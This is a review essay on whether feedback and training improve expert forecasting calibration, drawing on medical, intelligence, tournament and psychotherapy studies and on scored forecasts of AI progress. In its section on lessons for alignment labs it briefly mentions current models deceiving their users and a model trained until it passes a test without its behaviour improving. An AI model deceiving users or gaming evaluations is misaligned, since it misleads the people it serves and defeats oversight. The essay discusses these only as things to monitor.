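The experiments may also underestimate what experts could learn. A student has no reason to investigate why Miami is smaller than Las Vegas and will never use the answer again, but a researcher whose experiment fails may spend a week finding out why. That investigation is a form of environmental feedback, which improved the Brier scores of Stone and Opel's students more than calibration graphs did. An experiment lasting an hour or two cannot show the effect of years of such investigations. But deep knowledge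 of AI systems could also make researchers overconfident if they never check their calibration, just as the art lecture made students overconfident on the easier slides.

For predictions that won't resolve for decades, people need a method that doesn't depend on outcomes. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked people to list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one and stating a probability. This made them less overconfident than a control group. Alignment researchers could easily use this method for a forecast about 2045. But two years later, Fischhoff and a colleague tried it on forecasts of real events and did not find the benefit, and Sieck and Arkes mention further unpublished failures.

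## Trials of feedback and training with working experts and tournament forecasters

Unlike students answering quiz questions, cancer specialists care a great deal about what they predict, and like alignment researchers they often have to guess long before experimental results are available. Trials with such experts are therefore a better test than trials with students of whether feedback helps forecasters who already know their subject.

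### Cancer specialists predicting trial results

Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, randomly assigned 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma to a short training module or to no training. In the module, specialists predicted the results of five recently completed trials and then learned how accurate they had been. Both groups then estimated the probability that ongoing trials would meet their main goal, making 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials, or roughly eight each.

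The module made no detectable difference. The average Brier score was 0.21 with the module and 0.22 without it, a gap that chance could easily produce (p = 0.51). Discrimination was also similar. Given a successful trial and an unsuccessful one, specialists who had done the module would have rated the successful one higher 73% of the time, compared with 70% for the others. Both groups had a calibration index of 0.01, where zero is perfect.

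Five results are too few to reveal anything but a large error. If a specialist correctly gives each of five trials a 50% chance, there is more than a one-in-three chance that at least four will turn out the same way, and the specialist may wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic. But the small number of results probably isn't the whole explanation, because people in one of Niu and Harvey's inflation experiments, who were badly overconfident, unlike the cancer specialists, improved after only two rounds of feedback.

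If the calibration index is the reliability term of the Brier score, 0.01 means a typical gap of about 10 percentage points between the specialists' probabilities and the results, slightly better than the Canadian intelligence analysts managed. Removing the gap completely would have lowered the untrained group's Brier score only from 0.22 to 0.21, a change smaller than that score's margin of error of 0.02 in either direction. The specialists had much more to gain from better discrimination, but feedback on their predictions for five trials evidently didn't teach them which treatments succeed.

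Other cancer specialists have had more room to improve. In *Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?*, Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues (2020) asked 137 oncologists, without training them, to predict the outcomes of five ongoing trials each. Their average Brier score was 0.29, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%. Their average forecast was 34%, close to the 40% of trials that met their goal, and giving 34% for every trial would have scored about 0.24. They did worse because they moved their individual forecasts further from that average than their knowledge justified.

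Feedback might have helped a group like that more. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* found that investigators tend to be too optimistic about their own trials, so feedback might also be more helpful to people forecasting their own work.

### A calibration course for intelligence analysts

Kelly and Mandel tested the effect of much more training on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts, who took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours. After each of the course's six practice tests, the analysts saw the right answers and a summary of their calibration.

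The course also taught two techniques. In the first, someone who is 80% sure of an answer imagines choosing between two bets. One pays $1,000 if the answer is right, and the other offers an 80% chance of winning $1,000 on the spin of a wheel. They lower their confidence if they would rather spin the wheel, and raise it if they would rather bet on their answer. In the second, people assume their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust it.

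About a week before the course, and usually within five days after it, the analysts answered 40 questions about the populations of large cities. Half were true-or-false statements, for which they gave their confidence. For the other half, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure.

Across all 40 questions, average overconfidence fell from 21 points to 1, but this overstates the improvement because two opposite errors nearly cancelled out after the course. The analysts were still overconfident about their ranges, though much less than before, and their underconfidence about the true-or-false statements had grown. Their accuracy on those statements fell from 80% to 76%, which could be chance, and their confidence fell by even more.

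Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly made analysts less confident, rather than better at judging when they were likely to be right. If analysts had learned a general skill, those who improved more on one kind of question would be expected to improve more on the other, but they did not tend to. The course also warned far more about overconfidence than underconfidence and told people to start with extremely wide ranges, so some of the improvement in the ranges may show only that the analysts followed instructions.

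The study had no control group, and its questions were about facts, not future events. The lack of a control group would matter more if the analysts had improved on both kinds of question. Practice alone is unlikely to have made them more cautious about everything, including the questions on which they were already too cautious. An AI lab should find out whether its researchers are overconfident or underconfident before sending them on a course. If they resemble the Canadian analysts, whose real forecasts were also underconfident, a standard course could make their forecasts worse.

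### Doctors and auditors

Other researchers taught doctors about the cases they were judging. Kupf, Thanner and colleagues (2024), in *How accurate is clinical prognostication by oncologists during routine practice*, followed 18 doctors in a German hospital's cancer department for three separate months in 2019. As each of 736 patients went home, the doctors predicted whether the patient would be alive in six months and estimated how long such patients usually live.

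Before the second month, the doctors attended a lecture and received a brochure of survival figures for the 21 cancers they saw most often. The lecture advised them to start from the figures for similar patients and then adjust for the individual. They repeated the training before the third month.

The doctors' six-month predictions were right 72.6% of the time in the first month, 74.0% in the second and 84.3% in the third. The less experienced doctors improved most, from 60.7% to 81.1%. Outcome feedback can't explain much of this, because the third month began in September, before six months had passed for any of the patients from April. By then the doctors would have heard about some early deaths, but not the full results.

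The training may not explain all of the improvement either. Nearly all of it came in the third month, when the doctors also began giving probabilities, and putting a number on each case may have made them think harder. The researchers had also reworded the question after the first month, and the patients were different each time. Several doctors often judged the same patient, so the 2,427 predictions provide less evidence than the same number of independent predictions would. Because Kupf and colleagues did not collect probabilities before the training, they can't tell whether the training improved calibration.

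The training didn't clearly help with longer forecasts. The share of survival estimates that fell within a third of the true figure rose from 23.6% to 28.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. Kupf and colleagues suspect that doctors can't usefully predict an individual patient's survival beyond about a year.

Staal, Katarya and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised experiment with Dutch medical interns, reported in *Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration*. The interns first diagnosed 20 chest X-rays. One group learned whether each diagnosis was right, which is outcome feedback (Staal and colleagues call it performance feedback). A second group also saw the correct diagnosis and how to recognise it, and a third received no feedback. All the interns then diagnosed 10 more X-rays without feedback.

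On the last 10 X-rays, the interns without feedback were right 49% of the time and rated their confidence at 57 out of 100. Those who had learned only whether they were right scored 65% and rated their confidence at 64. Those who had also seen explanations scored 68% and rated their confidence at 64 too. So feedback brought confidence and accuracy closer together by making the interns more accurate rather than less confident. It did not help on difficult cases, but the test included only two of them.

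The interns were beginners who had a lot to learn about X-rays and saw 20 similar examples. A cancer specialist who sees five trial results has less to learn and fewer, less similar examples to learn from. An alignment researcher may be more like the interns when starting to use a new kind of experiment, and more like the specialists when predicting whether a large research programme will succeed.

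Du, Shelton and Whittington (2012), in *Does Supplementing Outcome Feedback with Performance Feedback Improve Probability Judgments?*, found that auditors were generally overconfident and became less so after outcome feedback. Adding performance feedback brought no further benefit and sometimes made their judgements worse. Benson and Önkal found roughly the opposite with students predicting football games, who improved with calibration feedback but little with outcomes alone. Perhaps the auditors had already learned from the outcomes that they were too confident, so a summary of their performance added nothing.

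### Geopolitical tournaments

Far larger studies come from forecasting tournaments, where volunteers predict world events over months or years. In 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, began a tournament between five research teams. One team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after two years.

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed three years of the project's data, with 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 people on 344 questions. IARPA chose questions, such as who would win an election in Taiwan, that were hard but would have clear answers, usually within a year. The questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and forecasters could change their probabilities at any time.

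The project randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive an hour of training or none. The training taught forecasters to check how often similar events had happened before, to average different opinions, and to use statistical models where they could. It also warned them about overconfidence and excessive caution. They took a quiz in which they rated their confidence and then learned how accurate they had been.

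| Group | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, with training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, with training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Moore and colleagues reported overconfidence of about 3 points across the whole tournament in their summary, and 2.1 in their detailed results. Either figure is small for such difficult questions. Training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone, and the benefit lasted all year. Untrained teams were also less overconfident than untrained individuals, but that difference could be due to chance. Teamwork had a clearer effect on accuracy.

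Even these forecasters were overconfident when they claimed certainty. They gave 100% in about 8% of their forecasts, and only 84% of those came true. Their 95% forecasts were better calibrated, coming true 90% of the time. The worst of the very confident forecasts came soon after a question opened, when the forecasters had little information. An alignment researcher who writes down each forecast once and never revises it makes all of their forecasts at that early stage.

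In each of the project's four years, trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters'. In the last year, trained forecasters noted which principles they had used for each forecast. Forecasts that used comparisons with similar past events were more accurate than those that used none of the principles. This is only a correlation, but it fits what the German doctors learned to do.

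A later IARPA programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, tested whether people forecast better with help from statistical models. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's entry. The team recruited 547 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and they worked on 398 questions over eight months in 2019. In the participants' second week, the team randomly assigned them either about 30 minutes of training or popular articles about forecasting that contained no practical tips. The training used cartoons to explain how to reason about probability and how far to trust a statistical model.

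Trained forecasters were more accurate than untrained ones by 0.56 standard deviations, which put the average trained forecaster ahead of about 71% of the untrained group. This is a large effect for half an hour of training. But the team reports it only for accuracy, so the forecasters may have become better calibrated, better at discriminating, or both.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues tested the app with football forecasts. It had only a modest effect, but the result suggests that general calibration training can help with forecasts on a different subject, even without an expert instructor.

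### Everyone in the tournaments received scores

These tournaments cannot show whether keeping score works, because the people without training were scored too. In the Good Judgment Project, everyone saw their Brier score once their first ten questions had closed, and the project updated it after each new result. Leaderboards also ranked the forecasters. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition had a leaderboard too, along with cash prizes for accuracy. So the experiments measured what training and teamwork add for people who already receive scores.

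Untrained people working alone in the Good Judgment Project were only about 4 points overconfident, compared with an average of 9 in earlier research, most of which did not involve forecasts. Scoring may be part of the reason, but the forecasters were also educated volunteers, many of whom spent several hours a week following the news. They also had to divide 100% among all the possible outcomes, which helps people avoid fixing on one of them. No group made the same forecasts under the same conditions without seeing scores, so nobody can tell how much scoring contributed.

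Moore and colleagues found that forecasters were well calibrated from the start, and found no difference in calibration between those with one, two and three years of experience. If people learned calibration from their scores, those with more years of scored practice should have been better calibrated. Moore and colleagues say in one place that calibration improved over the course of each year, but in another that they found no evidence of improvement with experience, within a year or across years.

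However, the comparison between years is flawed because the group of forecasters changed. After the first year, the project moved its most accurate people into a separate group of "superforecasters", and Moore and colleagues left that group out of the analysis. Removing the best forecasters would make experience look less useful than it was. But less committed people probably dropped out, which would make experience look more useful.

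Scoring may work by making forecasters accountable. That would explain the good early calibration, since accountability can take effect before anyone sees a score. Moore and colleagues also suggest that regular feedback may have helped forecasters remember what they learned in training. If so, the benefits of an hour of training might fade much sooner in a lab that never scores forecasts.

Workplace Insight's *Accurate feedback doesn’t necessarily dent people’s overconfidence* reports on a study of 3,388 competitive chess players, many of whom remained overconfident despite ratings that tracked their results. The finding is a reason not to assume that years of accurate scores will correct overconfidence, although judging one's own strength at chess is a different task from giving probabilities for events.

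The Hybrid Forecasting Competition gives clearer evidence that scores help the people who use forecasts, even if the forecasters learn nothing from them. Benjamin and colleagues gave more weight to forecasters with better records, and used a formula to make individual forecasts less extreme before combining them. In a simulation, they also dropped some of the worst performers each time a batch of questions closed. Dropping them improved the combined Brier score from 0.397 to 0.376 (on the original scale, which runs to 2) while using only 61% of the forecasts. Dropping a similar number of forecasters at random made the score slightly worse.

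### How the trials compare

The table sets out the trials whose training and tasks are easiest to compare.

| Trial | Training or feedback | Task and wait for answers | Starting bias | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doussau and colleagues | Results of five past trials | Ongoing cancer trials | Small | No detectable change |
| Kelly and Mandel | Course of 3–4 hours, six tests | Facts about cities, no wait | Over- and underconfident, depending on the question | Less confidence on both kinds of question |
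| Kupf and colleagues | Lecture and survival figures, twice | Patients' survival, six months | Not measured as probabilities | More accurate, but no control group |
| Staal and colleagues | 20 X-rays with feedback | More X-rays, no wait | Overconfident without feedback | More accurate |
| Moore and colleagues | One hour, then regular scores | World events, about four months | Slightly overconfident | Overconfidence halved |
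| Benjamin and colleagues | 30 minutes, then regular scores | World events, about three months | Not reported | More accurate |

The amount of training explains little of the difference between these results. Half an hour of training improved forecasts of world events, while a course of several hours made analysts worse on half of their questions. Whether people started out overconfident or underconfident explains more of the difference. Overconfident people became less overconfident in most of these studies, whether they were auditors, analysts estimating ranges or volunteers forecasting alone. People who were already well calibrated did not measurably improve, and underconfident people got worse.

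The content of the training also seems to matter. The doctors and the tournament forecasters learned to start from what had usually happened in similar cases, and the interns learned what different diseases look like on an X-ray. All of them became more accurate. Stone and Opel's students likewise benefited from a lecture on art.

Feedback and training can succeed on realistic tasks, since the Good Judgment Project's questions were real and difficult. A long wait for results may be a bigger obstacle than realism. The clearest benefits came on questions whose answers were available immediately or within a year, and the German doctors improved at six-month predictions but not clearly at longer ones. But no trial gave similar people the same training and varied only how long they waited for results, so the difference could come from the subject or the difficulty of the questions.

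The evidence therefore best supports a short course on base rates and probability, followed by regular scores, for people forecasting events less than a year away, though only the course has had a randomised test. None of these trials compared working experts who, for a year or more, received regular summaries of their calibration on real forecasts in their own field with similar experts who recorded the same forecasts but saw no scores. An alignment researcher would need that comparison to know whether a prediction log is worth keeping to improve their own judgement.

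## Therapy trials in which therapists see their patients' progress scores

In dozens of trials, psychotherapists have received progress feedback on their own patients. Patients fill in a short questionnaire at regular intervals, and the therapist sees the results. Many systems also warn the therapist when a patient is doing worse than expected. Therapists rarely foresee which of their patients will get worse, so they could plausibly learn a lot from this feedback, although it measures patients' symptoms rather than the accuracy of the therapists' predictions.

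### One patient, session by session

*Routine Outcome Monitoring* (Barkham, de Jong and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps: collecting data from the patient, sharing the results with the therapist and often the patient, and changing the treatment if necessary. To produce warnings, researchers work out an expected recovery curve from how scores usually changed in past patients who started out in a similar state. A new patient whose scores are much worse than the curve is "not on track".

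*Feedback-informed treatment versus usual psychological treatment for depression and anxiety* (Delgadillo, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) tested a system of this kind in England. Before each session, patients completed a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27 and an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21. For each starting score, the researchers calculated a range that should contain 80% of similar patients' scores at each later session. A score above the range set off a red signal.

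Suppose a patient starts with a depression score of 16. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Session | Expected score | Warning line | Patient's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | none | 16 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 14 | 19 | 17 |
| 4 | 13 | 18 | 19 |
| 5 | 12 | 17 | 16 |
| 6 | 11 | 17 | 13 |

The signal appears at the fourth session, when the patient is three points worse than at the start. Similar patients have usually improved by three points by this stage, so this patient is six points behind them. A therapist who compared only the patient's first and fourth scores might see just a bad week, since researchers using this questionnaire count a change as reliable only if it is at least six points.

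The therapists in the English trial had instructions to discuss the signal with the patient, look for whatever was hindering progress, take the case to their supervisor ahead of others, and make a plan. They could then use later scores to see whether the plan was working. In this example, the therapist might learn that the patient has lost a job and stopped doing the exercises set between sessions. They agree to deal with the job loss first, and by the sixth session the score is well below the warning line.

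Some systems also help the therapist find out why a patient is not progressing as expected. Barkham and colleagues describe a 40-item questionnaire for such patients that covers their relationship with the therapist, their motivation, their social support and difficult events in their lives.

### How much patients benefit

The largest analysis, *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out, treatment duration* (de Jong, Conijn and colleagues, 2021), pooled 58 studies with 21,699 patients and found a small benefit. Symptoms improved by 0.15 standard deviations more with feedback than without it (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). At that difference, the average patient in the feedback group would be better off than about 56% of patients treated without feedback. The difference would be about one point on the depression questionnaire used in the English trial.

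Two other reviews had similar results, although one reached a much more sceptical conclusion. Kendrick, El-Gohary and colleagues (2016) wrote *Routine use of patient reported outcome measures (PROMs) for improving treatment* for Cochrane, an organisation known for strict reviews of medical research. They could pool only 12 trials, rated the evidence as low quality, and found too little of it to support routine use. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Measurement Feedback Systems in Treatment*, by Rognstad, Wentzel-Larsen and colleagues (2022), used 31 randomised studies and found a small positive effect. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

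| Review | Studies pooled | All patients | Patients not on track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendrick and colleagues | 12 | 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.16) | 0.22 (0.09 to 0.35) |
| de Jong and colleagues | 58 | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.20) | 0.17 (0.09 to 0.25) |
| Rognstad and colleagues | 31 | 0.14 (0.08 to 0.21) | 0.29 (0.11 to 0.46) |

The intervals overlap, so the reviews disagree less about the size of the effect than about whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. The reviews must also have many trials in common, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than three separate sets of data would give. *Using progress feedback to enhance treatment outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas and Wolpert, 2025), a later survey of ten such analyses, lists overall effects from 0.07 to 0.40.

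Feedback may also keep more patients in treatment. In the 58-study analysis, an average of 20.9% of patients dropped out with feedback and 24.5% without it. The odds of dropping out were 1.19 times as high without feedback (interval 1.03 to 1.38). For randomised trials alone, the interval was 0.98 to 1.39, which includes no difference. The analysis found no clear effect on the share of patients who got worse, which was 4.6% with feedback and 5.4% without. Only four studies followed patients after treatment ended, too few to show whether the benefit lasts.

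### A large trial and its false alarms

In the English trial, Delgadillo and colleagues randomly assigned 77 therapists to use the warning system or to work as usual. They treated 2,233 patients in eight health service organisations. Therapists in the control group already saw graphs of their patients' scores, but without the expected curve or the red signal, so the trial comes close to testing the effect of the warning alone. The therapists with warnings also had a day's training in solving problems with treatment, which may explain part of the result.

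Feedback had no significant effect on symptoms across all patients. Among patients not on track, those whose therapists got warnings finished with depression scores 0.23 standard deviations lower than control patients and anxiety scores 0.19 lower. The depression figure probably overstates the effect, because it compares only final scores and the control patients had started about a point worse. After adjustment for starting severity, the difference in depression is about 0.8 points out of 27, or roughly 0.12 standard deviations.

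The effect on deterioration was more impressive. Among off-track patients, 11.1% in the control group finished reliably worse than they began, compared with 6.5% in the feedback group. The odds of deterioration were 1.73 times as high without feedback (interval 1.18 to 2.54). At those rates, feedback prevented one deterioration for about every 22 off-track patients.

The system also flagged 57.7% of patients, since two questionnaires and several sessions gave each patient many chances to be flagged. The control group shows how such patients fared without a signal. Of the 610 control patients who went off track, only 68 finished reliably worse, while more than half reliably improved. In all, 76 control patients got worse, so the system would have caught 89% of the deteriorations, though some signals might have come too late to help. It would also have raised a false alarm for 55% of the patients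 who did not get worse, which is tolerable because an alarm leads only to a conversation.

*A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* reports that about 20% of patients who were reliably worse at the fourth session later improved reliably, although the numbers were small.

Other trials found no benefit, including one by Errázuriz and Zilcha-Mano with 547 outpatients in Chile. De Jong and colleagues reported in a 2025 survey that warnings alone did not help, and the findings suggest that warnings can demoralise people who get no advice on how to respond. The survey also cites possible harm to inpatients with personality disorders. Progress feedback seems to work best for milder problems, perhaps because a small change of plan can make more difference in those cases.

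### Bias, and therapists who ignore the scores

The most serious reason to doubt the headline figure is probably that researchers in many of these trials judge success by the same questionnaire that sets off the warnings. Patients who discuss their scores with a therapist every week may start to report improvement because they know the therapist hopes for it. De Jong and colleagues found an average effect of 0.19 in studies that used the same questionnaire for both purposes and 0.08 in studies that added an independent one.

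Researchers' loyalty to their own systems may also affect the results. The average effect was 0.21 in studies in which a system's developer took part and 0.12 in the others, though the difference could be due to chance. An earlier analysis, restricted to trials by the research group that had introduced the method, found an effect of 0.53 for off-track patients, about three times the later estimate. Effects have also shrunk by about 0.02 a year since 2001, which could be explained by early enthusiasm or by better monitoring in the control groups.

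The benefit was no smaller in studies that did well on general ratings of quality. Those with a low risk of bias had an average effect of 0.20, though the interval was wide, from 0.01 to 0.39. De Jong and colleagues rated 31% of the randomised trials, and all of the non-randomised studies, as having a high risk of bias.

The trials could understate how much feedback can help, because many therapists did not use it. In a Dutch trial from 2012, only half of the therapists actively used the feedback, and only their patients benefited. But those therapists had chosen to use it, and may have differed from their colleagues in other ways. In an American trial from 2011, a third of clinicians never opened a report. Researchers who later read clinicians' notes found that feedback had played a part in about a fifth of sessions.

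Some therapists ignore the scores because they think a questionnaire is too crude for a complicated patient, and some because they fear that managers will use the results to judge them. *Barriers and facilitators in the implementation of routine outcome monitoring* (2026) combined 58 studies of clinicians' experiences and found that uptake depended on practical circumstances, on whether clinicians thought the scores were useful, and on how open they were to feedback on their work. Alignment researchers may well ignore their prediction scores too if their managers can see them.

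### Whether therapists learn to predict

All of these results concern whether patients get better. A therapist who responds well to a red signal can help a patient without becoming better at predicting who will need help. To measure that predictive skill, researchers have to ask therapists for predictions.

In one recent trial, described in the de Jong and colleagues survey, therapists estimated each patient's chance of reliable improvement at the first, fifth and tenth sessions. Therapists without feedback were too optimistic at all three sessions. A second group saw their patients' scores but got no warnings. Their expectations were just as high, but more of their patients improved, so they were better calibrated even though their judgement had not changed.

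A third group of therapists got warnings and support tools. Their patients also did better, and by the tenth session the therapists had lowered their expectations. Their judgement improved, but perhaps only because they believed the warnings about particular patients. If they had learned something general about their own optimism, they should also have made more realistic predictions for new patients at the first session, before any warning, but the survey mentions no such change.

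Therapists who learned from feedback might also need fewer warnings. In the English trial, 57.7% of patients in each group went off track, so therapists who got warnings were apparently no better at keeping patients from falling behind in the first place. This is weak evidence against learning, because the trial lasted only a year and its results don't separate the therapists' early patients from their later ones. A better test, which none of the trials described here ran, would switch the warnings off after a year or two and see whether the therapists still noticed which patients were in trouble.

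Delgadillo and colleagues assigned therapists, rather than individual patients, to each group because a therapist who used the system with some patients might learn from it and treat the others differently too. If this effect is large, trials in which the same therapist treats patients in both groups will underestimate the system's benefit.

Delgadillo, Deisenhofer and colleagues (2022) found that outcomes varied less between therapists when the therapists received feedback. Weaker therapists may have learned from their scores, or the warnings may have made up for what they continued to miss.

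For off-track patients, de Jong and colleagues found an average effect of 0.04 in studies that gave therapists only raw scores, 0.12 in studies that added curves of expected progress, and 0.36 in studies that also provided support tools. Raw scores show how each patient is doing, so they should have helped more if therapists were learning mainly by seeing results. The studies may have differed in other ways, but these figures suggest that most of the benefit comes from telling therapists which patients need attention and helping them decide what to do.

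Therapists can learn from other kinds of feedback. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a randomised trial in Germany in which independent raters scored trainees' therapy skills and suggested improvements. The trainees became more skilful, but their patients' depression did not improve any more than that of other trainees' patients. *The additional value of self-reflection and feedback on therapy outcome* (Kamp, Blanker and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Dutch pilot study that followed 131 patients through three stages. Patients' wellbeing rose when therapists began recording their own reactions to them, but did not rise significantly further when therapists began seeing the patients' scores. The study had no control group, so the first rise may have happened anyway.

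### What alignment researchers could copy

If the benefit comes mostly from timely warnings, other fields should copy the warnings and not count on the people who receive them becoming better forecasters. Some alignment work could support such a system. For example, a lab that regularly trains models to refuse dangerous requests, and tests each one several times during training, could use past runs to draw an expected curve for the refusal rate and flag any new run that falls well below it. The therapy trials suggest that the lab should decide beforehand who will investigate a flagged run and what they should check first.

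An AI safety lab would need an interim measure that is available within weeks and is known to predict the final result. Therapists have one, because researchers have compared thousands of patients' early scores with how they eventually did. A model's refusal rate halfway through training would be useful only if it had reliably predicted the finished model's behaviour in earlier runs. Even then, a new training method could make that past relationship misleading.

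The lab should also judge the final model with a different test from the one that sets off the warnings. If a team responds to every warning by training the model until it passes that test, the score may improve far more than the model's behaviour. In the therapy trials, researchers measured less than half as much benefit when they used an independent questionnaire.

Nobody has a measure like this for predictions about whether a safety method will work on much more powerful systems, or whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Researchers could track something in the meantime, such as how often current models deceive their users, and set a level that triggers a review. But they have no past cases from which to draw an expected curve, and they wouldn't know whether a model that stayed below that level was on course for a good outcome.

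## How well AI safety researchers and other experts have forecast AI progress

Researchers have for years forecast AI test scores, AI company revenues and the dates of particular AI achievements. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe against past cases, but enough of these smaller forecasts have resolved to show how accurate different groups were. Some of the forecasters have since made new forecasts.

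### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, who have excellent records at forecasting world events, and others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. They answered 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about risks as far ahead as 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the organisers scored the forecasts on those questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

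Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they gave to four things that happened. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
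| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results surely weren't independent, since better models improve all of these scores at once. If they had been, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. However closely the results were linked, the chance of all four can't exceed the chance of the least likely one, which the superforecasters put at 2.3% and the experts at 8.6%. Bad luck is therefore a poor explanation for the superforecasters' errors and a slightly better one for the experts'.

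Both groups expected green technology to progress faster than it did, the opposite of their mistake on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts also expected more carbon capture than the superforecasters did, and far more than happened. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them look more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

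Neither group's typical member beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether their judgement adds anything could start by comparing their forecasts with an extension of the current trend.

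### A survey of people who expected fast progress

Superforecasters are mostly generalists. The 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI developments, around the end of 2024 were much closer to the AI safety community. According to the research group Epoch AI, half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, like human extinction. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years.

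Respondents forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. They could also give a range they were 80% sure would contain the answer, and between 111 and 149 people gave a usable range for each question.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
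| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |

The median forecasts were close to the actual results on most of the benchmarks. (Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publishing, so the share of ranges in that row may be based on the older figure.) On Cybench, the median was 20 points too low. Some respondents had based their forecasts on the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend, and many thought AI companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

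The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But that can't explain the whole error. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. So people who were unusually optimistic about AI's abilities underestimated how much customers would pay for it, and they overestimated how much it would worry the public.

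### Errors in both directions

Older forecasts don't consistently underestimate AI progress. In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks, such as writing a top-forty song. For each task, the researchers gave the years by which it had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, checked 32 of these milestones and found that ten had happened, compared with the roughly nine that he estimated the researchers had expected by then.

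The median forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.19. Someone who knew that ten of the 32 would happen, and gave all 32 a 31% chance, would have scored 0.215, so the researchers had some idea of which would come first. When Levermore multiplied or divided the time until each forecast date by 1.5, the score worsened to 0.26 or 0.27. *Asterisk* magazine's *Through a Glass Darkly* notes that the experts were wrong only once when they were 90% sure, which was when they expected AI to beat people at the video game Angry Birds.

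This success is uncertain because the question was whether a leading lab *could* do each task within a year if it tried, which outsiders can't easily tell. Levermore thought the true number of milestones achieved might be anywhere from seven to 15. If it was 15, the experts had expected much slower progress than occurred.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) describes a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The analysis found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to expect faster progress than occurred. Forecasters who responded by predicting slower progress would have been less accurate over the following years.

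The clearest evidence that forecasters underestimated AI progress comes from 2025 and 2026. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

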